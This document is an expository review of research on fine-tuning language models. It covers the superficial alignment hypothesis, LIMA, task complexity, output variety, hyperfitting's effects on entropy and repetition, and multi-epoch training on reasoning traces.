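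Other small additions to the data supported the hypothesis that a model learns most of what it knows in pretraining. LIMA could hold a conversation although none of its training examples had more than one exchange. Retraining it with 30 conversations added raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1%. Adding six examples with unusual formatting requirements greatly improved its answers to such requests, including one for a marketing plan, a kind of document missing from the training set. Thirty conversations are too few to teach a model much about the world, so the ability to use them must have come largely from pretraining.

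The hypothesis has met two kinds of criticism. Raghavendra and colleagues tested whether a few examples are enough for a model to reach its best performance. They fine-tuned models on up to 10,000 examples, depending on the task, always for three epochs, and found that performance kept growing as a power of the number of examples. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared within the first 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes continued to decline. This supports the hypothesis's claim about format but not the idea that small sets are generally enough.

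Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, trained ten base models on 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets. LIMA gave no substantial gains over random samples from Alpaca and UltraChat, two general instruction sets. This is evidence against the benefit of careful selection, but not against small sets, since all the samples were the same size. Most of the tests measured mathematics, code and knowledge, which LIMA's how-to articles and stories were not meant to teach.

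The strongest later test is by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They argue that critics and defenders had talked past each other because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". They replace both with a quantity they call task complexity. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ,

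C(T at δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

The hypothesis is then that a pretrained model makes a short program enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one. The program can contain a prompt, a set of changes to the weights, or a compressed training set on which it fine-tunes the model before answering. LIMA's method is a program of the last kind. No one can compute the shortest program, but any program that reaches the target gives an upper limit on its length.

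Some of the limits are very low. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's score on GSM8K to 72.2%. Without any such program, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter version's BLEU score, which measures translation quality, from 22.6 to 34.4 on English-to-French translation. Programs this small can hardly contain enough information to teach a model arithmetic or French.

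The last gains can require a much longer program. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached its best GSM8K result only with a program of about 6 gigabytes. After its developers had given it their full post-training, which includes SFT, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference. That training had included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of the effect, so the researchers ran two additional tasks to check.

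These results help explain the findings of Raghavendra and colleagues, since a short program can do a task well even if doing it as well as possible requires a long one. They also weaken another objection. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) concludes that alignment is more than superficial, because a base model given only superficial changes, which were limited to its output layer, still trailed the aligned model on mathematics and truthfulness. Vergara-Browne and colleagues show that other programs are shorter and more accurate, so the remaining gap reflects a restrictive definition of "superficial".

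The hypothesis supports using small datasets much more than it supports training for many epochs. Under the 2026 test, one epoch and fifteen count as about equally superficial, because a program could store each example once and train on it any number of times with almost no increase in length. If models learn most of the format from 100 examples in three epochs, as Raghavendra and colleagues found, later epochs must also have another effect, possibly making the models' predictions more confident.

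The hypothesis also does not cover variety. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define a program as giving one output for each input, and the score depends only on that output, so a program that always recommends the same good restaurant gets full marks. A model could keep all its knowledge from pretraining, as the hypothesis requires, and still use only a small part of it when people repeatedly ask the same question.

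### Variety on LIMA's own questions

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) measured variety on 50 open-ended questions from the LIMA dataset, such as a request for help with time management. They drew five answers per question from each model, reduced each answer to its set of word stems, and computed the share of stems that two answers had in common. They did not train any model on LIMA's examples.

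| Model | Average similarity of two answers | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.11 | 149 |
| Llama 2, base, with example answers in the prompt | 0.24 | 261 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.34 | 552 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.36 | 355 |

The chat model's answers shared three times as much of their vocabulary with one another as the base model's answers did. In the second row, the prompt contained worked examples of how an assistant answers, and the model's weights did not change. Similarity still rose by 0.13, more than half of the 0.23 difference between the base model and the chat model. Prompting a model to answer as an assistant can therefore cause a large loss of variety, without any memorisation of training answers.

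Lake and colleagues argue that little of value disappeared. When a base-model answer had content that the chat model's answer lacked, the base-model answer tended to be unhelpful. The chat model also wrote longer answers that combined points the base model spread over several attempts. On a separate set of controversial yes-or-no questions, most of the base model's answers took one side, while the chat model more often presented both. A reader may therefore learn more from a single chat-model answer, even though asking again adds little.

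This account works better for questions of fact than for stories or personal advice, where a single answer can't contain all the good alternatives. Length may also affect the measure, because longer answers on one topic may share more words. But length can't explain everything, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the controversial questions were a quarter as long as the chat model's and more alike. The comparison also had no answers from several people to the same questions, so we can tell that the chat model's answers varied less than the base model's, but not whether they varied less than human writers' answers.

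The forum post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* discusses OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which users had found much more confident and less varied than the base model davinci. Many of them blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, but OpenAI later revealed that it had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. Fine-tuning on selected answers can evidently accompany a large fall in entropy. But highly rated samples may themselves be much alike, and a comparison with the base model can't separate the effect of such data from the effect of repeating it. Kopiczko and colleagues later varied the number of epochs directly and found that loss and quality diverged in reasoning models too.

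## Twenty epochs on 2,000 texts: sharper predictions and less repetitive writing

OpenAI and the LIMA researchers trained past the lowest validation loss because the answers kept improving, but neither group reported entropy. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (2024), Carlsson, Liu and colleagues measured loss, entropy, repetition and human preference on the same models. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 2,000 short pieces of fiction until the training loss was close to zero, which they call hyperfitting. This greatly lowered the entropy of the models' next-token predictions and made their writing much less repetitive.

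### Training until the loss is near zero

The training texts are plain stories of 256 tokens each, with no prompts or answers. Carlsson and colleagues trained on them for 20 epochs in batches of eight, or 5,000 updates, about ten times as many as in LIMA's run. They used a learning rate of only 0.000001, a tenth of LIMA's starting rate, to preserve what the models had learned in pretraining. The models were TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), DeepSeek 7B, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

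Almost all their experiments use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Base models often fall into loops under greedy decoding, and nobody has a settled explanation for why. When TinyLlama continued a story about a man remembering a family holiday, it repeated "He had to tell her he was going to be a dad" until it reached the length limit.

The researchers collected 300 passages from Wikipedia, BBC News and fiction. Each model received the first 32 tokens of a passage and continued it. Three freelance raters compared the model's continuation with the original and either chose the better text or called them equal. The preference score is the share of judgements in which the model won or tied, so a model as good as the original writers would score above 50%. If raters called a fifth of the pairs equal, for example, it would score 60%.

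The table gives scores for passages of 128 and 256 tokens, including the opening. The researchers computed the type-token ratio on the last 96 tokens of each passage, so length doesn't affect the comparison.

| Model and decoding | Preference, 128 tokens | Preference, 256 tokens | Type-token ratio, 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, greedy | 12.0% | 4.9% | 0.170 |
| TinyLlama, sampled | 31.8% | 21.1% | 0.282 |
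| TinyLlama, hyperfitted, greedy | 44.6% | 34.3% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek 7B, greedy | 37.7% | 17.1% | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek 7B, sampled | 50.0% | 35.6% | 0.497 |
| DeepSeek 7B, hyperfitted, greedy | 49.4% | 45.2% | 0.605 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, greedy | 35.0% | 25.6% | 0.345 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sampled | 50.5% | 38.5% | 0.570 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hyperfitted, greedy | 50.1% | 42.9% | 0.626 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, greedy | 48.7% | 34.4% | 0.506 |
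| Llama 3.1 70B, hyperfitted, greedy | 55.9% | 52.4% | 0.616 |
| Original texts | – | – | 0.738 |

With greedy decoding, hyperfitting raised every model's preference score. All the models except TinyLlama gained more on the longer texts, where loops have more time to develop. The gains were much smaller against sampled baselines (temperature 0.7, nucleus sampling at 0.9 and at most the 50 most likely tokens). At 128 tokens, the sampled and hyperfitted versions of DeepSeek and the smaller Llama did equally well. At 256 tokens, the smaller Llama's hyperfitted version led by 4.4 points. Each score rests on about 900 judgements, so chance could explain much of that lead, but not the larger leads for DeepSeek and TinyLlama. However, the researchers tried only one sampling setting, and a temperature of 0.7 may itself encourage loops.

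Much of the improvement probably comes from avoiding loops. The raters never agreed that a generated text was good if its type-token ratio was below about 0.4, and three of the four base models averaged less than that on the longer texts. But the raters also agreed that some texts with high ratios were bad.

A Llama 8B model trained on BBC News scored 59.3% at continuing fiction, while one trained on fiction scored 41.0%. The news-trained model also did best on Wikipedia and news, so the subject of the training texts mattered less than one might expect. Even very small sets worked to some extent. The researchers trained TinyLlama on fewer and fewer stories while keeping the number of updates at 5,000. Its type-token ratio stayed above 0.5 down to 16 stories, each repeated 2,500 times, and dropped sharply only at eight, when every batch was the same.

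Hyperfitting also lowered two models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The smaller Llama's accuracy fell from 65.4% to 58.9%, and DeepSeek's from 46.4% to 44.5%.

### Entropy in bits or in nats

Carlsson and colleagues measured loss and entropy at each position of the 300 human-written passages. For Llama 8B, perplexity rose from 13.1 to 103, and average entropy fell from 3.47 to 1.46. The average probability of the most likely next token rose from 48.4% to 74.4%.

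The paper gives no unit for entropy, but its other figures suggest bits. Pretrained models are usually fairly well calibrated on ordinary text, so a model's average entropy along a text should be close to its average loss on that text. This is because entropy is what the expected loss would be if the model's probabilities were right. The table converts the reported perplexities into losses in bits and nats.

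| Model | Loss in nats | Loss in bits | Reported entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 2.54 | 3.67 | 3.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.57 | 3.71 | 3.47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.27 | 3.28 | 2.84 |
| DeepSeek 7B, hyperfitted | 4.55 | 6.57 | 1.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hyperfitted | 4.63 | 6.69 | 1.46 |

If the entropies are in bits, all three base models have an entropy slightly below their loss. If they are in nats, all three models would be strongly underconfident, and the smaller Llama's entropy would be 0.9 nats higher than its loss.

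The reported probabilities support the same conclusion. On average, the smaller Llama gave 73.9% of its probability to its five most likely tokens. To reach an entropy of 3.47 nats, it would have to spread the other 26.1% at least as widely as an even split among 3,000 tokens. An even split among about 50 tokens would be enough for 3.47 bits.

Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) write in the follow-up study *Beyond Temperature* that hyperfitted models have an entropy of about 1.5 nats. This looks like Carlsson and colleagues' 1.46 with a different unit, but it could also be a rough figure for the follow-up study's own models, which range from 0.8 to 1.6 nats. Li, Ding and colleagues measured 2.1 to 2.6 nats for four base models. That is close to 3.47 bits, which equals 2.41 nats, although the models and texts differ.

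If the researchers measured entropy in bits, Llama's fell from 2.41 to 1.01 when converted to nats. The fall is 58% in either unit, so this is an entropy collapse.

The hyperfitted model is badly overconfident. Its loss is 4.63 nats, but would be 1.01 if its probabilities were accurate. In one example, a news text mentions "Manchester City". After "Manchester", the base model gave 42.3% to "United" and 21.0% to "City". The hyperfitted model gave them 92.8% and 2.0%, which raised the loss on "City" from 1.56 to 3.91 nats. Neither "Manchester" nor "United" appears in the training stories, so fine-tuning made the model more confident about a choice it hadn't been fine-tuned on. This is consistent with the argument about growing scores.

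These measurements also give an upper bound on demonstrator entropy, if we treat the people who wrote the 300 passages as the demonstrators. The 70-billion-parameter base model had a loss of 2.27 nats per token on their texts. A model's expected loss can't be lower than the writers' entropy, so their entropy is probably at most 2.27 nats, unless the model had memorised some of the passages in pretraining. At least 2.36 nats of the hyperfitted Llama's loss must then be KL divergence. But the writers' entropy could be well below 2.27 nats, so a model with an entropy of 1.01 nats isn't necessarily less varied than they are.

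### Copying, and variety across prompts

Because a model that has memorised 2,000 stories might write well by reciting them, Carlsson and colleagues measured the longest run of tokens that each continuation shared with the training set. Hyperfitting raised the average for Llama 8B from 4.0 to 5.8 tokens. Some continuations contained longer copied passages, up to 37 tokens for Llama and 40 for DeepSeek, but in a further 1,000 texts per model, fewer than 2% had a match of more than ten tokens.

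Shorter matches became more common in Llama's fiction continuations. The share with a match of more than five tokens rose from 38% to 85%, while on Wikipedia it stayed at 4%. Stock phrases could partly explain this, since the base model's fiction had many such matches too.

The researchers also built a citation blocker. When the last five tokens match a passage in the training set, the blocker lets the current word finish, then sets the probability of the passage's next token to zero. With the blocker, preference for Llama's longer texts fell only from 42.9% to 41.2%, and preference for TinyLlama's rose from 34.3% to 35.0%. Recitation therefore contributed little to the ratings.

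The researchers used Self-BLEU to measure how much continuations of different passages resembled each other. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts have in common, on a scale from 0 to 100. For each continuation, they took the highest BLEU score against any other continuation by the same model. The average of these scores fell from 1.5 to 1.1 for TinyLlama and from 2.4 to 1.4 for DeepSeek, but rose from 0.9 to 1.0 for Llama. The highest score for any pair fell in all three models, and TinyLlama's fell from 96.8 to 36.0. The base TinyLlama had evidently written nearly the same text for two different openings, probably because both continuations had ended in the same loop.

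Self-BLEU here measures variety across prompts, not among several continuations of one opening.

Which continuation a model ranks as most likely also depends on chance. The researchers trained Llama 8B on the same 2,000 stories in three different orders, one of which only swapped two stories. Any two of the resulting models ranked different next tokens first at roughly 30% of positions in the human-written passages. As in the earlier example of a model that names one card suit nearly every time, training concentrates probability on one option, but small accidents help determine which one. The differences may occur mostly where several tokens were almost equally likely to begin with, but the researchers did not check this.

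Three such models would together give more varied continuations than any one of them. Training on these stories can therefore still produce the alternatives, even if a user of a single model rarely sees them.

### Less repetition at the same entropy

Hyperfitting and lowering the temperature both make a model's predictions sharper, but Carlsson and colleagues doubted that the two are equivalent, because temperature doesn't change how a model ranks tokens. They suggested that training to a very low loss teaches a model to rank acceptable tokens first, and called this "top-rank encouragement".

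Li and colleagues tested the temperature explanation, mainly on TinyLlama. Like Carlsson and colleagues, they used 2,000 texts, but they trained for 260 epochs, 13 times as many, so the two papers describe rather different models. The longer run may not matter much for repetition, because in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the type-token ratio had nearly doubled by epoch 20. The ratio typically peaked between epochs 80 and 140.

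For each context, the researchers chose a temperature that lowered the original model's entropy to the hyperfitted model's average. The temperature needed was about 0.59. They then compared 30 sequences of 256 tokens from each version.

| TinyLlama | Entropy (nats) | Type-token ratio | Repeated token pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.083 | 0.400 | 59.2% |
| Original, temperature about 0.59 | 0.875 | 0.397 | 60.4% |
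| Hyperfitted | 0.862 | 0.684 | 14.0% |

The hyperfitted model repeated itself far less at almost the same entropy. The researchers conclude that hyperfitting changes which tokens the model ranks highest, an effect they call rank reordering.

Suppose, for example, that a story has just repeated the sentence "He was tired", and the base model gives a probability of 30% to "He" as the next word, 20% to "The" and 10% to each of five other words. A temperature of 0.5 changes these to 50%, 22% and about 6%. Greedy decoding chooses "He" with or without this change, so the loop continues. If training instead gave 50% to "The", 22% to "He" and about 6% to each of the others, the entropy would be the same, but greedy decoding would choose "The" and the story could stop repeating itself.

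The result of the temperature comparison was almost certain in advance, however, because changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens, so greedy decoding writes the same text at every temperature. The adjusted and unadjusted models agreed on the top token 99.7% of the time, and the remaining differences are probably due to rounding. Any training method that changed the greedy text at all would have passed this test.

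Sampling from the original model at a temperature of 0.59 would have been more informative, because random draws can break a loop. Carlsson and colleagues came close to this by sampling their baselines at a temperature of 0.7. Sampling raised TinyLlama's type-token ratio only from 0.170 to 0.282, while hyperfitting raised it to 0.600. Li and colleagues report a similar result for two other models with min-p sampling, which drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. Min-p sampling gave ratios of about 0.5, compared with nearly 0.7 for hyperfitting. Neither comparison made the models' entropies equal, but both support the conclusion that sharper probabilities alone don't explain the gain.

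Qwen2.5-1.5B provides a better test because the researchers trained it in two ways that gave almost the same entropy. One run updated all the parameters. The other used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Entropy (nats) | Type-token ratio | Repeated token pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.483 | 0.315 | 66.2% |
| All parameters trained | 1.230 | 0.434 | 65.2% |
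| LoRA in all layers | 1.224 | 0.575 | 24.8% |

Updating all the parameters halved the entropy and changed almost half of the model's top choices, but barely changed the share of repeated token pairs. This run also reached the lower training loss, so a model can fit its training texts more closely, make much sharper predictions and change many of its top choices without becoming less repetitive.

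Repetition can also fall with little change in confidence. In Carlsson and colleagues' tests, the chat version of DeepSeek had a type-token ratio of 0.562 on the longer texts, compared with 0.322 for the base model. But its most likely next token had an average probability of 53.0%, only four percentage points higher than the base model's.

### Which tokens move up, and in which layers

Li and colleagues checked where the tokens chosen by the hyperfitted TinyLlama ranked in the original model. Over 256 steps of writing, 60.9% of the chosen tokens ranked first in the original, 26.2% ranked second to tenth, and 12.9% ranked lower. These percentages are rough because 256 steps is about the length of one continuation. They also report a correlation of only 0.43 between the two models' rankings of the vocabulary, but most of the vocabulary has almost no chance of appearing at any given point,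 so its order hardly affects the text.

When the researchers repeated the analysis on human-written text, the tokens promoted to first place from ranks two to ten were mainly near-synonyms and variations in style or sentence structure. Only a small fraction of those promoted from below rank ten avoided a repetition. Hyperfitting evidently changes far more than is needed to break loops. This fits the shuffled-data result, in which different runs ended with different top-ranked tokens.

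Perhaps hyperfitting simply makes certain words more likely everywhere, such as words that are common in stories. To test this, the researchers found the 500 tokens whose rank had improved most on average and measured how much their scores had risen. They then added part of that rise to the original model's scores in every context:

new scores = original scores + α · average rise

The researchers conclude that the promotions depend on context, so that a word moves up only where it fits. If a fixed preference for the promoted words explained the effect, the original model should have become less repetitive, but with α at 0.5 its type-token ratio fell from 0.449 to 0.215.

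This is good evidence against a simple preference for those 500 words, but it doesn't rule out every fixed preference. The researchers never added the whole rise, which would take an α of 1, and they left the rest of the vocabulary unchanged. They report harm even at an α of 0.01, where the ratio was 0.409. But the same original model had a ratio of 0.400 in the temperature test, so a difference of this size could come from the choice of texts.

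To find where in the network the changes occur, Li and colleagues compared the internal values of the original and hyperfitted models layer by layer. TinyLlama's first ten layers changed little. The distance between the two models' values was 22.0 after layer 21 and jumped to 81.6 after layer 22, the last. The researchers also computed the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions share the variation in a layer's values:

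participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along direction i. If all the variation lies along one direction, the ratio is 1, and if ten directions share it equally, the ratio is 10. Hyperfitting raised the ratio by about 81 in TinyLlama's last layer and by 18 to 36 in the last layers of the three other base models. The researchers suggest that the extra directions help the model separate rare tokens that it previously treated similarly. The measurements fit this idea but don't show that the expansion causes the reordering.

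To test the location more directly, the researchers applied LoRA to only the last five layers. In three of the models, the type-token ratio ended between 0.59 and 0.61, close to or above the result for LoRA in all layers. In TinyLlama it rose only from 0.400 to 0.469, about a quarter of the gain from training all the parameters. Changing the last layers is therefore enough to produce most of the effect in some models, but not in TinyLlama, the model the researchers analysed most closely.

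### One continuation per prompt

With greedy decoding, a model always continues a given opening with the same text, whether it is the base model or the hyperfitted one. Greedy outputs can show that a text repeats itself less, or that texts for different openings have little in common, but not how many different continuations a model would give to one opening.

Li and colleagues call the result "deterministic diversity". The phrase is accurate for variety of vocabulary within a text, but a deterministic model will produce the same ending each time someone reruns a prompt to get different endings to a story.

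The same limit applies to MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of human texts. Li and colleagues report that, with greedy decoding, hyperfitted models scored 0.82 to 0.91 and the original models scored 0.01 to 0.08, out of a maximum of 1. They don't explain why one hyperfitted Llama scored only 0.27 on fiction in a separate test. A high score suggests that the texts, pooled across openings, are about as varied as human writing, but a model could achieve that with a single fixed continuation for each opening.

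Carlsson and colleagues used greedy decoding to keep chance out of the comparison and left sampling from hyperfitted models to later work. They warn that such models may behave almost deterministically even when sampled at a temperature of 1. Their figures for human-written text suggest a weaker effect. If the most likely token always had the hyperfitted Llama 8B's average probability of 74.4%, sampling would pick it ten times in a row about 5% of the time. For the base model, whose average is 48.4%, this would happen about 0.07% of the time. The hyperfitted model would be far more predictable, but its longer continuations would still almost never be identical.

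The model may be more certain when continuing its own text, though, because that text contains fewer words to which it assigns low probability than human writing does. If its most likely word had a probability of 97% at each step, it would choose the most likely word at ten steps in a row 74% of the time. Measuring the effect would require drawing many continuations of the same opening from each model at the same sampling settings.

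A comparison with people would also need several human continuations of each opening, but the study had only the original one. Within individual texts, even the best hyperfitted model used fewer different tokens than the human writers, with a type-token ratio of 0.626 compared with 0.738 for the original passages.

These experiments also trained on stories, so their results may not carry over fully to instruction sets. An assistant's answer to a factual question has a natural end, while a continuation of a story can go on until it falls into a loop. Carlsson and colleagues hyperfitted two chat models, but trained them on the same stories and tested them on plain text openings. The chat version of Llama 8B was already much less repetitive than the base model, and hyperfitting raised its type-token ratio only from 0.557 to 0.620. The average probability of its top-ranked token still rose from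 50.1% to 74.0%, almost the same increase as in the base model. For a model that is already an assistant, hyperfitting may therefore reduce repetition much less than it does for a base model, while making the model just as overconfident.

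## Up to 256 epochs on a few hundred reasoning examples

Hyperfitting made stories less repetitive, but stories have no correct answers to check. In February 2026, Kopiczko and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on mathematics and science questions, training base models on long chains of reasoning for up to 256 epochs. The models memorised their training examples and became worse at predicting new ones, but they solved far more problems.

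### The fixed-update comparison

For their main runs, the researchers used traces from Dolci, the post-training data of Olmo 3. They built nine nested sets of 200 to 51,200 traces, each twice as large as the previous one. Each update used one trace, and runs were capped at 51,200 updates, so doubling the set halved the number of epochs. Each run had its own learning-rate schedule, so it produced a separate model and not a snapshot of one long run.

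The three base models were Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. The tests were the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and 198 questions from GPQA. The models made 16 attempts at each AIME problem and four at each GPQA question, at a temperature of 0.6. Accuracy is the share of correct attempts, and pass@n is pass@k with k equal to the number of attempts per problem.

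The table covers runs that used the whole budget. Each cell gives the results for Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, in that order and in percent. Accuracy and pass@n are averages over the three tests, and token accuracy refers to the training set.

| Epochs | Traces | Accuracy | Pass@n | Token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 / 15.0 / 8.4 | 40.1 / 35.2 / 28.8 | 75.7 / 76.6 / 76.6 |
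| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6 / 18.9 / 16.2 | 47.5 / 44.1 / 37.4 | 78.8 / 79.4 / 81.5 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 / 25.4 / 21.8 | 54.1 / 54.4 / 43.1 | 84.1 / 84.2 / 88.5 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 / 33.4 / 29.1 | 63.8 / 62.8 / 50.3 | 92.2 / 91.6 / 96.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 / 37.6 / 25.7 | 68.5 / 70.9 / 50.7 | 98.0 / 97.7 / 99.9 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 / 36.2 / 22.9 | 73.7 / 61.6 / 49.7 | 100.0 / 100.0 / 100.0 |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9 / 34.4 / 18.7 | 69.0 / 62.1 / 40.3 | 100.0 / 100.0 / 100.0 |
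| 128 | 400 | 38.4 / 30.4 / 12.4 | 71.5 / 61.4 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 100.0 / 100.0 |

Olmo3-7B's accuracy more than doubled by 16 epochs and then stayed level. The Qwen models' accuracy peaked and then declined, and the smaller one ended below its two-epoch result. Even so, in all three models, 128 epochs on 400 traces beat one epoch on 51,200 traces.

In this table, more epochs always mean fewer traces, so the declines have two possible causes. Qwen3-4B may do badly at 128 epochs because it trained on each trace too often, or because 400 traces cover too little mathematics. The researchers also ran shorter schedules, which allow comparisons between runs on the same traces with different numbers of epochs, but the runs with more epochs also have more updates.

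Repetition also helped with traces from two other teachers, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B. In the first version of the paper, the researchers report that the advantage of repetition was much smaller when they trained only on incorrect traces from Qwen3-8B. If repetition taught models only the layout of a reasoning trace, incorrect traces should have worked nearly as well, unless many of them broke off before reaching an answer.

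### Validation loss up, entropy down

As the number of epochs grew, training loss approached zero and loss on the held-out traces rose substantially. The average entropy of the models' next-token predictions on those traces fell. Accuracy improved even though the models were overfitting badly by the usual standards.

Demonstrator entropy is the same for every model tested on the same traces, so the rise in validation loss comes entirely from KL divergence. The fall in the models' own entropy suggests that overconfidence accounts for a good part of it. Reasoning traces can differ in many harmless ways. If the teacher wrote "Let me check this", a model that nearly always writes "Wait" at that point incurs a large loss on the first word but may still reach the same result. Kopiczko and colleagues conclude that validation loss is an unreliable guide to reasoning performance, as Zhou and colleagues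 had found for perplexity in LIMA.

The entropy curve is weaker evidence about variety, because the researchers measured entropy on the teacher's text and not on the model's own. They also had no figure for the teacher's entropy, so the curve shows that the models became more confident but not whether they became less varied than the teacher. For the runs with a Qwen3-8B teacher, they could easily have calculated this figure from the teacher's probabilities on its own traces.

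### Unfinished answers

Much of the gain in accuracy came from models completing more of their attempts. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens, and an attempt that hits the length limit before giving an answer counts as wrong. Models trained for one epoch finished 24% of their attempts, while those trained for 32 epochs finished about 89%. The researchers infer that repetition teaches a model to end a long chain of reasoning, and that one pass over even 51,200 different traces does not.

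A later version of the paper breaks down Olmo3-7B's 792 attempts at GPQA questions:

| Epochs | Traces | Finished | Correct, of all attempts | Correct, of finished attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

Overall accuracy tripled, but a finished answer was no more likely to be right after 16 epochs than after one. The last column probably understates the 16-epoch model's improvement slightly, because the one-epoch model may have finished mainly the easier questions.

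One way to adjust for this is to score every unfinished attempt as a random guess among GPQA's four options. The one-epoch model would then score 30.6% and the 16-epoch model 40.4%. The gap would shrink from 26.8 points to 9.8, so nearly two thirds of the gain could have come from any change that made the model stop and pick an option, while the rest may have come from better reasoning.

Response lengths in another experiment fit this account. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed models through eight epochs of training on reasoning traces. Responses became much longer at first, often just when performance was weakest, and then shorter as performance recovered. The early checkpoints kept exploring unproductive paths.

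### What pass@n reveals about variety

Unfinished attempts lower pass@n too. If the one-epoch Olmo3-7B had a 31% chance of finishing each GPQA attempt, regardless of the question, 23% of the questions would have no finished answer in four tries. The share would be higher if unfinished attempts clustered on hard questions. The rise in pass@n from 40.1% to 73.7% is therefore poor evidence that the model tried a wider range of ideas after 32 epochs.

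The difference between pass@n and accuracy is good evidence against a total loss of variety, though. If the 32-epoch model had given the same answer to a problem at every attempt, its pass@n would have equalled its accuracy, 38.8%. Its pass@n was instead 34.9 points higher, so at least 34.9% of problems, averaged over the three tests, had both successful and failed attempts. Some of those failures were unfinished answers, but probably not most, since 89% of attempts finished. At 128 epochs the difference was still 33.1 points for Olmo3-7B, 31.0 for Qwen3-8B and 25.2 for Qwen3-4B, all larger than after one epoch. A model can evidently still give several different answers to a new problem after training has pushed its token accuracy on the recorded traces to 100%.

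The later declines in pass@n are harder to interpret. Qwen3-4B's pass@n fell by 13.1 points between 16 and 128 epochs, but its accuracy fell by 13.3, so the model mostly got worse. Qwen3-8B looks more like it lost variety, because its pass@n fell by 9.3 points between 16 and 32 epochs while its accuracy fell by only 1.4. Over the same interval, however, Olmo3-7B's pass@n rose by 5.2 points with almost no change in accuracy. The researchers list a single random seed, and solving one more or one fewer AIME problem changes the average by 1.1 points, so swings of several points may be chance. Other studies of mathematics training have found more clearly that pass@k falls as training continues.

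Pass@n also doesn't measure variety among correct solutions. A model that proves a result by the same method 16 times scores the same as one that finds five different methods.

### Token accuracy as a stopping rule

Stopping based on validation loss would have ended training far too early, so Kopiczko and colleagues propose adding epochs until token accuracy on the training set stops rising. This takes almost no extra compute, because the training program already computes the predictions, and it needs no held-out data.

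The rule works well for Olmo3-7B, whose accuracy levels off as token accuracy reaches 98%, but it stops training slightly late for the Qwen models. Qwen3-8B did best at a token accuracy of 97.7%, and Qwen3-4B at 96.1%. Waiting for 100% token accuracy would have lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 6.2 points, about a fifth of its peak. Developers also can't use the rule to decide how many traces to collect, and the researchers say the best number depends on the model and the data.

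Nor does token accuracy show when variety begins to fall, because it counts only top choices.

Sixteen or 32 epochs is a high number by pretraining standards. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), which uses signs of memorisation to decide how often to reuse text in general training, describes a widely cited limit of about four epochs, after which repetition brings diminishing returns. It also notes that gains were reported for the model Phi-4 from up to 12 epochs on synthetic text. But pretraining researchers usually judge repetition by its effect on loss, and by that measure the runs of Kopiczko and colleagues would also have looked like failures.

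### Existing skills, new skills and forgetting

Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that memorising 400 traces helps with different problems because repetition elicits abilities the pretrained model already has. In their view, the model becomes confident in its own ways of reasoning, which differ from those in the validation traces but still lead to correct answers. They compare this to entropy minimisation, which improves reasoning by training a model to be more certain. They present the idea as one interpretation and call the cause of the effect an open problem.

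If repetition mainly elicits skills the model already has, it should be less useful for a skill the model lacks. Sheikh (2026) tested this in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* with a made-up task, multiplying two five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens. The base model succeeded 0.2% of the time. After the same number of updates, a model trained repeatedly on a small set of worked solutions solved 37.9% of new problems, and a model that saw many more solutions once solved 66.3%. This supports the elicitation reading, though the base model could solve most of a small sample when it had four times as many tokens, so the skill it lacked was a short method.

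Eliciting one ability could still damage others, so Kopiczko and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU, a knowledge test. Olmo3-7B's score fell whether they repeated 200 traces or used the same number of updates on fresh ones, but it fell less with repetition. One likely reason is that updates become weaker once a model has fitted its training answers, as in the season example, whereas fresh traces keep changing the model in new ways.

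MMLU is a narrow check because the researchers scored it by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. A model gets the same score if its probabilities become much sharper but stay in the same order.

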